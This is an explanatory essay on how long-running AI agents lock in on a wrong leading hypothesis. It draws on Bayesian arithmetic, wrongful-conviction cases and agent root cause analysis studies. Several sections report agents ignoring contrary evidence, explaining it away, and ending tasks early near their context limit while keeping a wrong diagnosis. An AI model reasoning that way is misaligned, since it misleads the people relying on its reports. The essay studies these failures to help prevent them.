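# Keeping long-running AI agents open to revising their leading hypothesis

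## What a long-running agent believes, and what good revision looks like

A long-running AI agent is a language model that works on one task for hours or days, using tools such as web search, a command line or a database, while people check on it only occasionally. Many of these tasks are investigations, such as finding out why a service keeps failing or where a wrong figure in the accounts came from. Soon after it starts, the agent has a leading hypothesis, the explanation it currently treats as most likely and acts on. This gives the agent something to test, but it also affects which logs the agent opens, how it reads them and what it writes down for later. As a result, the agent can hold on to a wrong hypothesis despite a good deal of evidence against it.

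### How the agent works

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass, the model reads its instructions, the work so far and the latest tool results, then writes some reasoning and a command. Software around the model, called the scaffold, prompts it, runs its tools and manages its memory. The scaffold executes the command and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next pass. The trace is the full log of reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

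The model can read only what fits in its context window, a fixed amount of text measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A few hours of server logs will overflow it. Bigger windows help only partly, because recall gets worse as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' design, which relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. It also points to the training text, in which short sequences are more common than long ones.

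Engineers therefore shorten the record. In compaction, the model summarises its own history when the window is nearly full and starts again from the summary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details in the summary, drops redundant tool outputs, and also retains the five files it opened last. Agents also write notes to files outside the window and read them back after a reset. A Claude model playing Pokémon kept maps, tallies and combat strategies this way over thousands of game steps. Some systems add sub-agents, which may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. For coding runs of several hours, Anthropic has used a planner, a generator and an evaluator, with written artifacts to carry context between sessions. A session is one continuous run, after which only the stored notes and files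 carry over.

All of these methods tend to keep conclusions and lose the observations behind them. Anthropic's guide recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest forms of compaction, on the grounds that an agent seldom needs to see a raw result twice. That is probably right most of the time for writing software, but an agent investigating a problem may need to look at the raw result again. A memory graph that looked like a leak on Monday may look like something else on Wednesday, after disk errors have turned up, and by then the agent may have only the word "leak". The guide itself warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

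### In what sense it has beliefs

For practical purposes, an engineer can infer an agent's beliefs from what it says when asked, ideally as a probability ("0.6 that Monday's release is at fault"), and from what its actions assume. This doesn't require deciding whether a language model believes things as a person does. An agent's statements and actions can disagree. For example, an agent that gives a disk failure a probability of 0.3, then spends nine hours reading application code without once querying the disk, is acting as though the disk were ruled out. When the two disagree, the actions are often a better guide to where the investigation is heading.

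In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching and reading. They compared the model's internal activations across runs at the fourth step. Where the activations were more alike, the runs also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35), though much of this was because the runs had retrieved the same documents. Mehta and Datta reserve the term "premature commitment" for early settling that prevents useful revision, which their measure cannot distinguish from other early settling. The agent was mostly right on 62 questions and gave mostly the same wrong answer on 21, and the activations were about equally alike in both groups. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that the shared answer is correct. These were short tasks of at most 25 steps on an older model, but an agent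 can also settle on a wrong answer in longer tasks.

### Updating on evidence: the outage example

Suppose a service keeps failing and an agent has to find the cause. It considers three hypotheses: H1 is a memory leak in Monday's release, H2 is a failing database disk, and H3 is a faulty network switch. For simplicity, exactly one of them is true. The agent initially gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

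Bayes' rule fixes how far these numbers should move when evidence E comes in. For any two hypotheses, its odds form is:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

The left side is the odds after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Evidence is diagnostic, meaning it distinguishes between the hypotheses, when this ratio is far from 1.

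The agent first finds high memory use (E1). A leak would produce that with probability 0.9. But a slow disk or a bad switch also makes requests pile up in memory, so E1 has probability 0.8 under each of those. The likelihood ratio of H1 to H2 is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the odds rise only slightly, from 2:1 to 2.25:1, even though the leading hypothesis predicts high memory use.

Next the agent rolls the release back, and the errors persist (E2). The probability of this is only 0.05 under H1, since removing the faulty code should remove the fault. Under H2 and H3 it is again 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.8, or one sixteenth, so the odds change from 2.25 to 1 in favour of the leak to about 7 to 1 in favour of the disk.

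| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of E1 if true | After E1 | Probability of E2 if true | After E1 and E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: memory leak in Monday's release | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| H2: failing database disk | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| H3: faulty network switch | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.23 |

Each new column is each current probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divided by the total so that the column adds up to 1 (the last is slightly over because of rounding). The update on E2 also assumes that, under each hypothesis, E1 doesn't change the probability of E2.

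The inputs are guesses, but in this case the result doesn't depend much on their exact values. If the agent had put the probability of E2 under H1 at 0.2 instead of 0.05, the leak would still have dropped to 0.30 and the disk would still lead with 0.53. The leak stays ahead only if the agent thinks errors would continue after a rollback more than about 36% of the time even when the release caused them.

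The disk's probability rose to 0.68 because the leak became much less probable. Both pieces of evidence were equally probable under H2 and H3, so they did not help the agent distinguish the disk from the switch, and the odds between the two are still 3 to 1.

### Lock-in and overreaction

Suppose an agent sees E2, writes in its notes that the leak must have corrupted a cache that the rollback did not clear, and leaves H1 at 0.63. To stay at 0.63, the agent has to treat persistent errors as just as probable under a leak as under a bad disk, which means raising 0.05 to 0.8 after seeing the result, even though its explanation is possible because caches do survive rollbacks. This is lock-in, which means holding the leading hypothesis so firmly, and so early, that evidence which should change it no longer does.

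Explaining evidence away is sometimes correct. If the deployment log shows that the rollback never reached half the servers, the errors would probably have persisted whatever the cause, and E2 should count for little. But the agent needs to check its explanation, for example by clearing the cache to see whether the errors stop. If it just writes down the excuse and moves on, it has used an untested assumption to dismiss the most diagnostic evidence it has.

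Overreaction is the opposite error, changing a belief by more than the evidence justifies. An agent that reads high memory use and goes from 0.60 to 0.95 on the leak has overreacted, because that change requires a likelihood ratio of almost 13 and E1's is only 1.125. An agent can also overreact against the leading hypothesis. After E2, the leak still has a one-in-ten chance of being the cause. If the agent sets that probability to zero, no later evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule, since zero times anything is zero. Reporting the disk as the confirmed cause at 0.68 is also an overreaction, because the switch is still at 0.23.

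Fixing one error can easily cause the other. An instruction to doubt the leading hypothesis at every step might free an agent that has locked in on a wrong one, but it might equally make an agent that is reasoning well abandon a correct diagnosis because of one odd log line. Good revision therefore means changing a belief about as much as the evidence warrants, and how often an agent changes its mind is a poor measure of that.

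### Four biases that distort revision

Anchoring is the pull of an early value or idea on later judgement, whether or not it was informative. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested for it by asking a model to make the same decision twice, in separate calls. In one example, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company chooses what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new package, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. That number is arbitrary, so a systematic shift towards it is anchoring. The study tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. It used 2024 models answering single questions, so it doesn't show how today's agents behave over a long task. In real investigations the first idea usually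 carries some information, so some pull towards it is right, but it is hard to say how much.

Unlike anchoring, which needs no search for evidence, confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. In the outage, an agent with this bias searches the logs for "out of memory", finds forty matches, and never searches for "disk timeout". The matches are all real, but the agent looked only for evidence of the cause it already suspected.

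Tunnel vision, a term familiar from studies of wrongful convictions, occurs when a whole investigation narrows to one suspect or theory and investigators filter all later evidence through it. It describes the state of the entire inquiry, whereas confirmation bias can affect a single query or reading. Suppose a lead agent tells three sub-agents to find a memory leak. One of them finds slow disk writes and files them under "effects of memory pressure" because its instructions have no other heading for them. That sub-agent may have reasoned well within its brief, but the inquiry has still lost the rival explanation that the disk is at fault.

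Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. An agent has spent five hours on a patch for the leak. E2 comes in, the agent correctly lowers H1 to 0.10 in its notes, and it then works on the patch for three more hours because so much of it is done. What should count is the cost and benefit of the remaining work. (The patch might be worth finishing anyway, if it fixes something else.)

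Escalation concerns continued investment, and lock-in concerns belief, so either can occur without the other. The agent with the patch revised its belief properly but kept working on the patch. A new session that reads "cause: memory leak" in the stored notes has put no work into the leak, yet it is locked in, dismissing the failed rollback as a glitch and holding H1 at 0.63. A check based on stated probabilities would catch the second agent's lock-in but miss the first agent's escalation, because the first agent's probabilities are fine.

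### Why narrowing is sometimes right

An agent that gave every explanation equal attention would waste most of its search time. Suppose that after E1 each of the three causes takes an hour to check and each check is conclusive. The agent finds the fault in about 1.5 hours on average if it starts with the most probable cause and works down, and in about 2.5 hours if it works in the reverse order. Trying the leak first is therefore good practice, but an observer who saw only that first hour could not tell whether the agent was searching sensibly or was fixated on the leak.

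Rival hypotheses also take up room in the context window. Anthropic advises engineers to find the smallest set of useful tokens for the job, and the evidence for twenty unlikely explanations competes with the evidence for the two that matter. So builders have a reason to let an agent drop the unlikely explanations from its context, provided it can recover them from its files.

Committing does not make the answer more accurate, though. When Mehta and Datta added an instruction to commit to one reasoning strategy, run length varied 28% less than with neutral filler text of the same length, but accuracy did not improve. Agents can also settle on a hypothesis for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit. Ending an investigation because the context window is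 nearly full does not make its leading hypothesis more likely.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish statements of the character and conduct they intend for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side.

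A few other provisions bear on long investigations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Agents often meet these because the person who assigns the task tends to supply the first hypothesis ("Monday's release broke it, find the leak"). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes new guidance on using past context without overgeneralising from it, which also suits an agent reading its own old notes. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task shows signs of being a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. This guards against one form of motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion because it is welcome), in which an agent concludes that it is in a simulation because that would be convenient.

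The 2025 version dealt with mistaken reasoning more directly. It listed avoiding factual and reasoning errors, and expressing uncertainty, among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). It also treated execution errors as a separate risk from misaligned goals. The new version merges the two under failures originating with the model, a change that Mowshowitz regrets. Lock-in would usually count as an execution error, since an agent can pursue the right goal and still misread the evidence.

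Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. The contrast matters somewhat in practice for an investigating agent, because a rule about honest reporting covers what the agent tells people, and an agent can sincerely report its 0.63 after explaining away the rollback. Keeping that number responsive to evidence is a habit of inquiry that the agent has to maintain through hours of work nobody reads. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports, and says it is testing new training methods to teach the values.

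## What wrongful convictions show about premature certainty

Wrongful convictions are among the best-documented cases of people holding on to a wrong hypothesis. Police and courts keep records, public inquiries sometimes retrace an investigation step by step, and DNA tests have sometimes shown who committed the crime. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, Findley and Scott (2006) reviewed a period in which DNA had cleared more than 170 convicted people, and saw tunnel vision in almost every case.

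### Three sources of tunnel vision

Findley and Scott trace tunnel vision to ordinary cognitive bias, to pressure from institutions, and to rules that teach or require it.

The biases include confirmation bias and, according to the summary in the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Tunnel Vision*, hindsight bias and outcome bias. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem to have been predictable all along, and outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out. Hindsight bias can do harm while a case is still open. *Understanding Tunnel Vision*, from the same agency, explains that once detectives have a theory, it can come to seem inevitable, and the suspect's earlier conduct starts to look like a sign of guilt.

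Institutional pressure comes from public demand for an arrest, heavy caseloads, and the way a case moves between offices. Prosecutors typically receive a file full of evidence against the accused, with little about other suspects or facts that don't fit. If a prosecutor agrees with the police after reading that file, the agreement counts for much less than an independent second opinion.

Police and court rules can contribute to tunnel vision. Many police forces use the Reid technique, an interrogation method that assumes the suspect can be broken down and will then confess. Rules of evidence sometimes keep exculpatory material out of a trial, and appeal courts limit what a convicted person can reopen. A detective who follows all of these rules carefully may still develop tunnel vision, so better training for individuals can't fully prevent it.

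### The early shift to a suspect

In *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation*, Rossmo (2021) writes that investigations start to go wrong when detectives shift prematurely from an evidence-based investigation to a suspect-based one. They stop working out what happened and who might have done it, and start collecting material to prosecute the person they have decided is guilty. Detectives have to make this shift at some point in every case that reaches trial, but it is dangerous to make it before they have gathered the evidence.

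The main investigator of Catherine Carroll's murder in Newfoundland concluded within 24 hours of her body's discovery that her son, Gregory Parsons, was the killer. A public inquiry under Commissioner Lamer later found that the police had read Parsons' demeanour as suspicious, ignored contradictory evidence and pushed witnesses towards their theory.

After the shift, detectives can treat almost anything as support. Guy Paul Morin was tried for the murder of a nine-year-old neighbour, which he did not commit. The prosecution argued that his absence from the child's funeral showed a guilty conscience. But police commonly watch such funerals in case the killer turns up, so attending could also have counted against him. His absence therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the provincial inquiry called the evidence worthless.

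Rossmo and Pollock (2018), in *Case Deconstruction of Criminal Investigative Failures*, looked for this pattern across many cases. They collected 275 failed investigations and kept the 50 that scored highest on how much information was available and how far people agreed that the investigation had failed. Of these, 43 were wrongful convictions. For each case, two researchers, at least one of them an experienced major-crime investigator, reviewed the transcripts, inquiry reports and press coverage, listed the causes of the failure and mapped how one led to another.

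They listed 363 causes, about seven per case. Confirmation bias came up most often (37 times), followed by tunnel vision (24). Cognitive biases contributed to 86% of the cases. Investigators misjudged the reliability of a piece of evidence in 92% of cases and failed to collect evidence in 58%. Often a high-profile crime led to a rush to judgment and an early focus on a suspect, then to tunnel vision and confirmation bias, and finally to mistakes about evidence.

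The percentages call for some caution because the researchers knew every case had failed and had to infer states of mind from documents. They also classed a cause as personal whenever another detective could have acted differently, so their finding that 61% of causes were personal depends partly on that rule. Confirmation bias appeared in 17 of the 19 cases with a rush to judgment, but also in about three-quarters of the whole sample. The project is more useful for showing how these faults connect than for measuring how much each one matters.

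### The Milgaard case

On 31 January 1969 someone raped and fatally stabbed Gail Miller, a nursing assistant, as she walked to her bus stop in Saskatoon, Canada. A court convicted David Milgaard, who was 16 at the time of the murder and had nothing to do with it. Rossmo reconstructs the investigation, partly from documents from the public inquiry into the conviction.

Police first suspected a serial rapist who was active in the neighbourhood, and they were right. The lead went cold when the rapes stopped after the murder, although a rapist who had just killed someone might well stop for a while. Detectives eventually checked 208 suspects. Meanwhile, they found belongings from Miller's purse between her body and Albert Cadrain's house, a block and a half away. Milgaard had visited Cadrain on the morning of the murder with two friends, Ron Wilson and Nichol John, on a trip to buy drugs. All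 three visitors denied knowing anything about the murder. Cadrain later told police that there had been blood on Milgaard's clothes, although nobody else had noticed any, and the police began trying to link Milgaard to the killing.

The trail of belongings was real evidence, but only that the killer was connected to the house. Larry Fisher, the rapist police had first been looking for, lived in the basement, and Milgaard was visiting upstairs. The trail was about as likely if Fisher was the killer as if Milgaard was, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

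Detectives questioned the teenagers repeatedly. After a night in jail, John, who was also 16, said she had seen Milgaard stab Miller. An eyewitness account is strong evidence if it is true, but John's story had changed many times and she was under heavy pressure. Rossmo gives a formula for combining strength with reliability:

P(final) = r × P(if reliable) + (1 − r) × P(before)

Here r is the probability that the evidence is reliable, P(before) is the probability of guilt without the evidence, and P(if reliable) is the probability of guilt if the evidence is fully reliable. If Milgaard's guilt had a probability of 0.10 before the statement, and a fully reliable eyewitness would raise it to 0.95, then the probability after the statement is about 0.87 when r is 0.9 but only 0.27 when r is 0.2. The police and the prosecutor treated John's account as though r were close to 1.

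Detectives pressed John because they suspected Milgaard, and her statement then made them suspect him more, so it was not independent confirmation either.

Several other facts counted against the theory, before and after the trial:

| Contrary evidence | What people did with it |
|---|---|
| There was blood beside the body but none where John said the stabbing took place | Police took John's statement at face value |
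| The knife had cut Miller's coat but not her uniform, so the coat must have come off and gone back on | John described nothing like this, and police still believed the account |
| Milgaard had very little time in which to commit the murder | Police did not consider the timing |
| Semen at the scene contained type A antigens, but tests indicated that Milgaard's semen would contain none | The pathologist suggested an improbable genital injury |
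| Some witnesses supported Milgaard's innocence | Police discounted them |
| Fisher's wife said that her husband might be the killer | Police dismissed this because a court had already convicted Milgaard |

People made an elaborate excuse only for the semen result. They mostly gave the other items too little weight or none, so a reviewer who searched the file for far-fetched explanations would have found one and missed most of the problem. The last row is different because the police used an earlier conclusion, the conviction, as a reason not to look at new evidence, even though the conviction had added no facts about who killed Miller.

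Some evidence never reached the investigators. The crime laboratory overlooked semen stains on Miller's uniform, and nobody tested the semen recovered at the autopsy. By the time a laboratory in England matched the stains to Fisher in 1997, Milgaard had spent 23 years in prison.

### What experiments add

A case history cannot show what the same detectives would have concluded if they had not fixed on a suspect so early. Experiments can come closer to answering this, because researchers can give every participant the same case file and vary one thing about how they read it.

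O'Brien and Ellsworth asked people to read a police file and name the likely murderer halfway through. Almost everyone named the obvious suspect. The second half pointed to a stronger suspect, but readers still tended to blame the first, according to Overcoming Bias' *The Butler Did It, of Course!*. In a second experiment, asking people why their suspect might be innocent reduced the bias. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, cite a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations from this research. They add that merely asking people for alternative hypotheses did not help. This may be because people can list other suspects without reconsidering the case against the first.

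*A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) reports two further experiments on what happens when people expect others to judge their work. The case file covered a shooting and included reports of interviews with 22 witnesses. Its early pages pointed to Bill Briggs. The victim had fired him, he had no alibi, and a shop clerk hesitantly placed him three blocks away fifteen minutes before the shooting. Later pages moved the time of the shooting back by an hour, revealed cocaine in the victim's bedroom, and introduced a nephew who had a gambling problem and was due an inheritance.

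In the first experiment, O'Brien randomly assigned 123 students to four groups. The first group expected others to rate how persuasively they argued for their conclusion, the second expected questions about their procedure, the third expected a check on whether their answer was right, and the control group expected none of these. Compared with the controls, the first group read ambiguous evidence as more consistent with Briggs' guilt and proposed more lines of inquiry about him. They also changed their opinions on general questions, such as how far to trust a line-up, to fit the case against him. The other two groups did not differ from the controls.

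A second experiment with 96 people found the same pattern on fewer measures. Participants did not have to name a suspect halfway through, which might explain the weaker result, but O'Brien also introduced a prize and changed some of the instructions. Participants still proposed more inquiries into Briggs if they expected to have to persuade someone. Expecting to argue a case seems to have affected what they believed, or at least what they wanted to investigate.

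Experienced professionals also show the effect. *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) reports an experiment by the legal psychologist Steve Charman in which experienced police officers read incriminating, exonerating or neutral evidence about a suspect, rated the suspect's guilt, and then assessed four further items. The more strongly they believed in guilt at the start, the more they trusted an informant and the more closely they thought the suspect matched a facial composite of the criminal. Trusting the informant more can be reasonable, because good grounds for thinking someone guilty are also grounds for believing an informant who says so. But guilt does not change how closely a suspect's face resembles a composite. An officer who sees extra resemblance because of a prior belief, and then becomes more confident in that belief because of the resemblance, has counted the same evidence twice.

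Lenz and colleagues tested whether short instructions would protect police against premature certainty. They gave 293 current and future German officers a file based on a real Dutch case, in which a court convicted an innocent man of killing one child and attacking another. Half the officers named the most likely culprit, and half wrote two scenarios of what might have happened. The officers then learned that the suspect could not have reached the crime scene before 17:27, leaving at most seven minutes for the crime. Half of each group listed ways this evidence supported their first analysis, and the other half listed ways the evidence contradicted it.

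The instructions made no difference to how guilty the officers thought the man was. The four groups' average ratings were between 42 and 45 on a scale of 100. But they did affect what the officers wanted to do next. Those who looked for contradictions proposed more steps that would test an assumption, and those who wrote scenarios proposed more steps that were not about a particular suspect.

Neither result is very secure. In a pilot, people rated the suspect's guilt at 51 before they saw the new evidence, compared with 41 for an unknown person. That difference is too uncertain to show that the file created much bias. The coders who classified the proposed steps agreed only a little over half the time, and both effects on next steps weakened when Lenz and colleagues included only the officers who had followed the instructions. Still, a one-off instruction to consider being wrong probably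 isn't enough. Lenz and colleagues report that Niccolson and Rassin's *The effect of confession evidence on conviction, and considering alternative scenarios*, a study of 230 Dutch police officers, did not replicate an earlier reduction in bias.

### Why more evidence may not help

The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag showed in *First Impressions Matter* (1999) how a fairly modest rate of misreading evidence can keep people from abandoning a wrong theory, even as evidence accumulates. Under Bayes' rule, they should eventually abandon it, and the order in which the evidence arrives should not affect their final belief.

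Their model has two hypotheses, and each item of evidence points to the true one with probability t, which is above one half. The agent updates correctly on what it thinks it has seen, but when an item contradicts the hypothesis it currently favours, it unknowingly misreads the item as support with probability q.

Take an agent that favours the wrong hypothesis. Items that really support its belief arrive with probability 1 − t, and it misreads a further tq as support. It reads the remaining t(1 − q) correctly, as evidence against. On average, the wrong belief grows when

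(1 − t) + tq > t(1 − q)

which simplifies to

q > 1 − 1/(2t)

If t is 0.6, the threshold is one in six. Out of 100 items, about 60 contradict the wrong belief and 40 support it. An agent that misreads ten of the 60 as support counts 50 on each side, so on average its confidence doesn't change. If it misreads more than ten, further evidence tends to make it more confident in the wrong belief.

Suppose q is 0.3. Of 100 items, the agent then reads about 58 as supporting its belief and 42 as opposing it. Each item has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a lead of 16 items takes the agent from even odds to more than 600 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. An accurate reader of the same 100 items would typically reach odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of the right one. Lock-in isn't certain in this model, since a run of correctly read items can still bring the agent back. But if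 the agent starts with a three-item lead for the wrong hypothesis, or odds of only about 3.4 to 1, it has a 62% chance of never returning to even odds.

Weak evidence is the most dangerous kind here. The threshold is a misreading rate of about 9% at t = 0.55, compared with 44% at t = 0.9. This fits the cases, where much of the evidence was a suspect's manner or a vague resemblance. A search that finds fewer but more diagnostic items is therefore safer than one that collects many suggestive ones.

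Misreading evidence as its opposite is a strong assumption, and people in the Milgaard case more often ignored contrary evidence than reversed it. If the agent instead ignores each contrary item with probability q, then by the same arithmetic the wrong belief grows once q exceeds 2 − 1/t, which is one in three at t = 0.6. That threshold is twice the one for misreading, but an investigator could plausibly ignore a third of the contrary evidence.

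The model also treats every item as equally strong and keeps q constant. In practice, one very strong item, such as a DNA match, can overturn a belief built on a hundred weak ones. But the more Charman's officers already believed in a suspect's guilt, the more guilt they read into the evidence. If q rises with confidence in this way, a wrong belief becomes harder to correct the longer it lasts.

### Objections to this evidence

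Rossmo and Pollock chose cases in which the investigation had failed, and they admit that researchers rarely study successful ones. Detectives may fix on a suspect on the first day in thousands of cases and be right. We therefore can't infer from the 86% figure how often cognitive bias leads to a wrong result, or even whether bias is rarer in good investigations. The case histories still show how investigators can hold on to a wrong theory despite contrary evidence, and the experiments don't have this selection problem, because O'Brien compared randomly assigned groups that read the same file.

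Hindsight also makes the contrary evidence look clearer than it was. The warning from Fisher's wife stands out to anyone who knows he was the killer, but detectives in a large murder case hear many warnings. A Canadian court said that police strategy should not "be subject to minute after-the-fact analysis", and in another case a judge rejected a claim of tunnel vision even though police had given some leads less than full resources (the Public Prosecution Service of Canada describes both). This objection weakens the criticism of how police handled the wife's warning. It applies much less to the semen result and the missing blood, because anyone could have compared both with the theory at the time without knowing who the killer was.

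Snook and Cullen (2009) defend early narrowing as an efficient heuristic, a shortcut that usually works well for people with limited time and attention. They also complain that nobody has defined tunnel vision well enough to study it, a point Rossmo and Pollock accept. Much of this is right, just as it makes sense for an agent to check the most likely cause of an outage first. In most crimes that police solve, the answer comes from a victim or a member of the public, and Rossmo agrees that a rush to judgment does no harm by itself if it is accurate. But a shortcut for choosing whom to investigate first does not justify giving no weight to a contrary result that arrives later.

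### What carries over to agents

Some of the causes are specific to people and their institutions. An agent has no promotion to lose, does not get tired, and has not told a victim's family that the killer is in custody. It also has no adversarial role unless someone gives it one, but builders can do that without meaning to. An instruction such as "make the case that Monday's release caused the outage" resembles the one O'Brien gave to the persuaders. It would be safer to ask for the cause first and the argument later. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they respond to such instructions as the students did.

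The arithmetic of misreading applies to any investigator, human or software, whose leading hypothesis affects how it reads evidence. An agent session that treats a cause in old notes as settled does what the police did with Milgaard's conviction. A lead agent that tells its sub-agents what to look for, then counts their reports as independent support, repeats what the detectives did with Nichol John. Agents also read much faster than detectives, so one that often misreads contrary log entries could become almost certain of the wrong cause within minutes, long before anyone checks on it.

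## When AI agents cling to a hypothesis, and when they do not

Researchers can test an agent on hundreds of cloud software failures whose causes they already know. They inject a fault, such as a slow disk, into a test system, record the monitoring data and ask the agent to find the cause, a task called root cause analysis. The systems consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network, so a fault in one often causes errors in another several calls away.

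### How two studies count anchoring

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios on six open models with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. Each run had to end with three ranked hypotheses. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 runs for sixteen kinds of reasoning failure. It was told to mark anchoring when an agent had the chance to explore but offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. A separate label, failure to update belief, covered agents that kept a claim after later evidence contradicted it.

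Only the second label comes close to lock-in. An agent that immediately suspects the disk, checks it and is right could get the anchoring label without having ignored anything. Still, runs with either label were correct less often, by at least 15 percentage points. This is a correlation, and a hard fault might cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Even the best model had the right location and type of fault among its three hypotheses in only 36% of cases on the easier test system and 9% on the harder one.

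Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of alert at a time. Accuracy fell without the alerts from metrics or logs, but it often rose without the alerts about calls between services. Those alerts were numerous and noisy, and the agents tended to focus on which services called each other and neglect other relationships, such as which machine hosted which service. This result at least roughly matches the model of misreading, which predicts that large amounts of weak evidence are dangerous.

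Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, use a stricter definition. They define "anchor lock" as keeping an early hypothesis despite later conflicting evidence, which is nearly the same as lock-in. They collected 5,000 runs, 500 from each of ten pairings of a model with an agent framework (a ready-made scaffold). Two of the researchers then coded every wrong diagnosis by two models in one framework, ThinkDepth.ai. They found anchor lock in 14 of the 50 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (28.0%) and 36 of the 104 failures by Qwen 3.5 Plus (34.6%), or about 3% and 7% of each model's 500 runs in that framework.

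Other faults were more common, and one run could have several. In 86% of Sonnet's failures, the agent misinterpreted a measurement, for example by blaming the wrong side of a call. In 68% of Qwen's, it blamed a link between services that it had never tested. Such faults can also hide anchoring, because an agent that misinterprets or never requests a contrary measurement sees no conflict to respond to.

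With Qwen, the ThinkDepth.ai agent averaged 51 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 43 when it was right. Requiring a minimum number of steps would therefore probably do little for these agents, since their failed runs were already longer.

### The noisy Ad service

Lu and colleagues trace one incident in an online shop where a disk fault on a storage node showed up only as slow responses further along the chain of calls. The agent fixated on the Ad service, which was always noisy, and never checked the storage layer beneath the services.

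Lu and colleagues code this case as salience bias, meaning that the agent trusted the most prominent signal, rather than as anchor lock, though it looks like a clear case of anchoring. They also code several omissions. The agent did not compare the incident with a healthy period, probe the machines' resources or check whether the supposed cause came before the symptom, and it dropped a source of evidence after a query failed or returned nothing.

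If the Ad service produces errors on an ordinary day, those errors are about as likely when the disk is at fault as when the Ad service is (a likelihood ratio close to 1). One comparison with data from before the incident would have shown this, and would probably have helped more than a general instruction to keep an open mind.

To prevent such failures, Lu and colleagues added two components to the agent. The Verifier makes the agent audit its plans before it starts and reconcile its draft verdict with the evidence it has gathered. The Grounder gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query. The researchers tested both on 400 incidents, with five runs each, using the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

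| Version of the agent | Correct diagnoses | Rounds of queries | Tokens per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.5% | 14.1 | 177,000 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | 19.2 | 344,000 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | 16.3 | 212,000 |
| With both | 52.5% | 18.7 | 319,000 |

With both additions, the agent in the Ad service case investigated the storage layer and found the disk problem. But the Verifier alone almost doubled the number of tokens for a gain of 4.1 points, and some of that gain may come simply from doing more work. No version in the comparison used the same number of extra tokens without the checks. The Grounder gained slightly more with far fewer extra tokens, which suggests that agents sometimes seem stubborn because they don't know what data exists.

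It is also unclear how much the additions reduced anchoring. On a different set of incidents, seven of the eleven failure types Lu and colleagues tracked became significantly rarer, but they give no separate before-and-after figure for anchor lock. The share of runs in which the agent abandoned a source of evidence after an error fell from 15.1% to 4.7%, but misread measurements did not become rarer (11.8% before, 13.6% after). That makes sense, since an agent can still reconcile its answer with evidence it has misunderstood.

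### Ignored evidence in scientific work

The widest survey of how agents treat evidence is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026). It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks were routine workflows, such as setting up a molecular simulation or training a model to predict a material's properties. In others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution, work out a hidden circuit, or find a molecule's structure from its spectra. Planning a chemical synthesis fell between these two kinds of task. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

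To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, then link related steps, such as a test result to the judgement that used it. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. It counted a test result as ignored evidence if nothing linked it to a later judgement or hypothesis. If a trace had no link from an old hypothesis to a revised one, the program recorded that beliefs never changed in that trace.

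Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and never updated a belief in 71%. In 26% of traces, they revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it. They stated a hypothesis without testing it in 53%, and they ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

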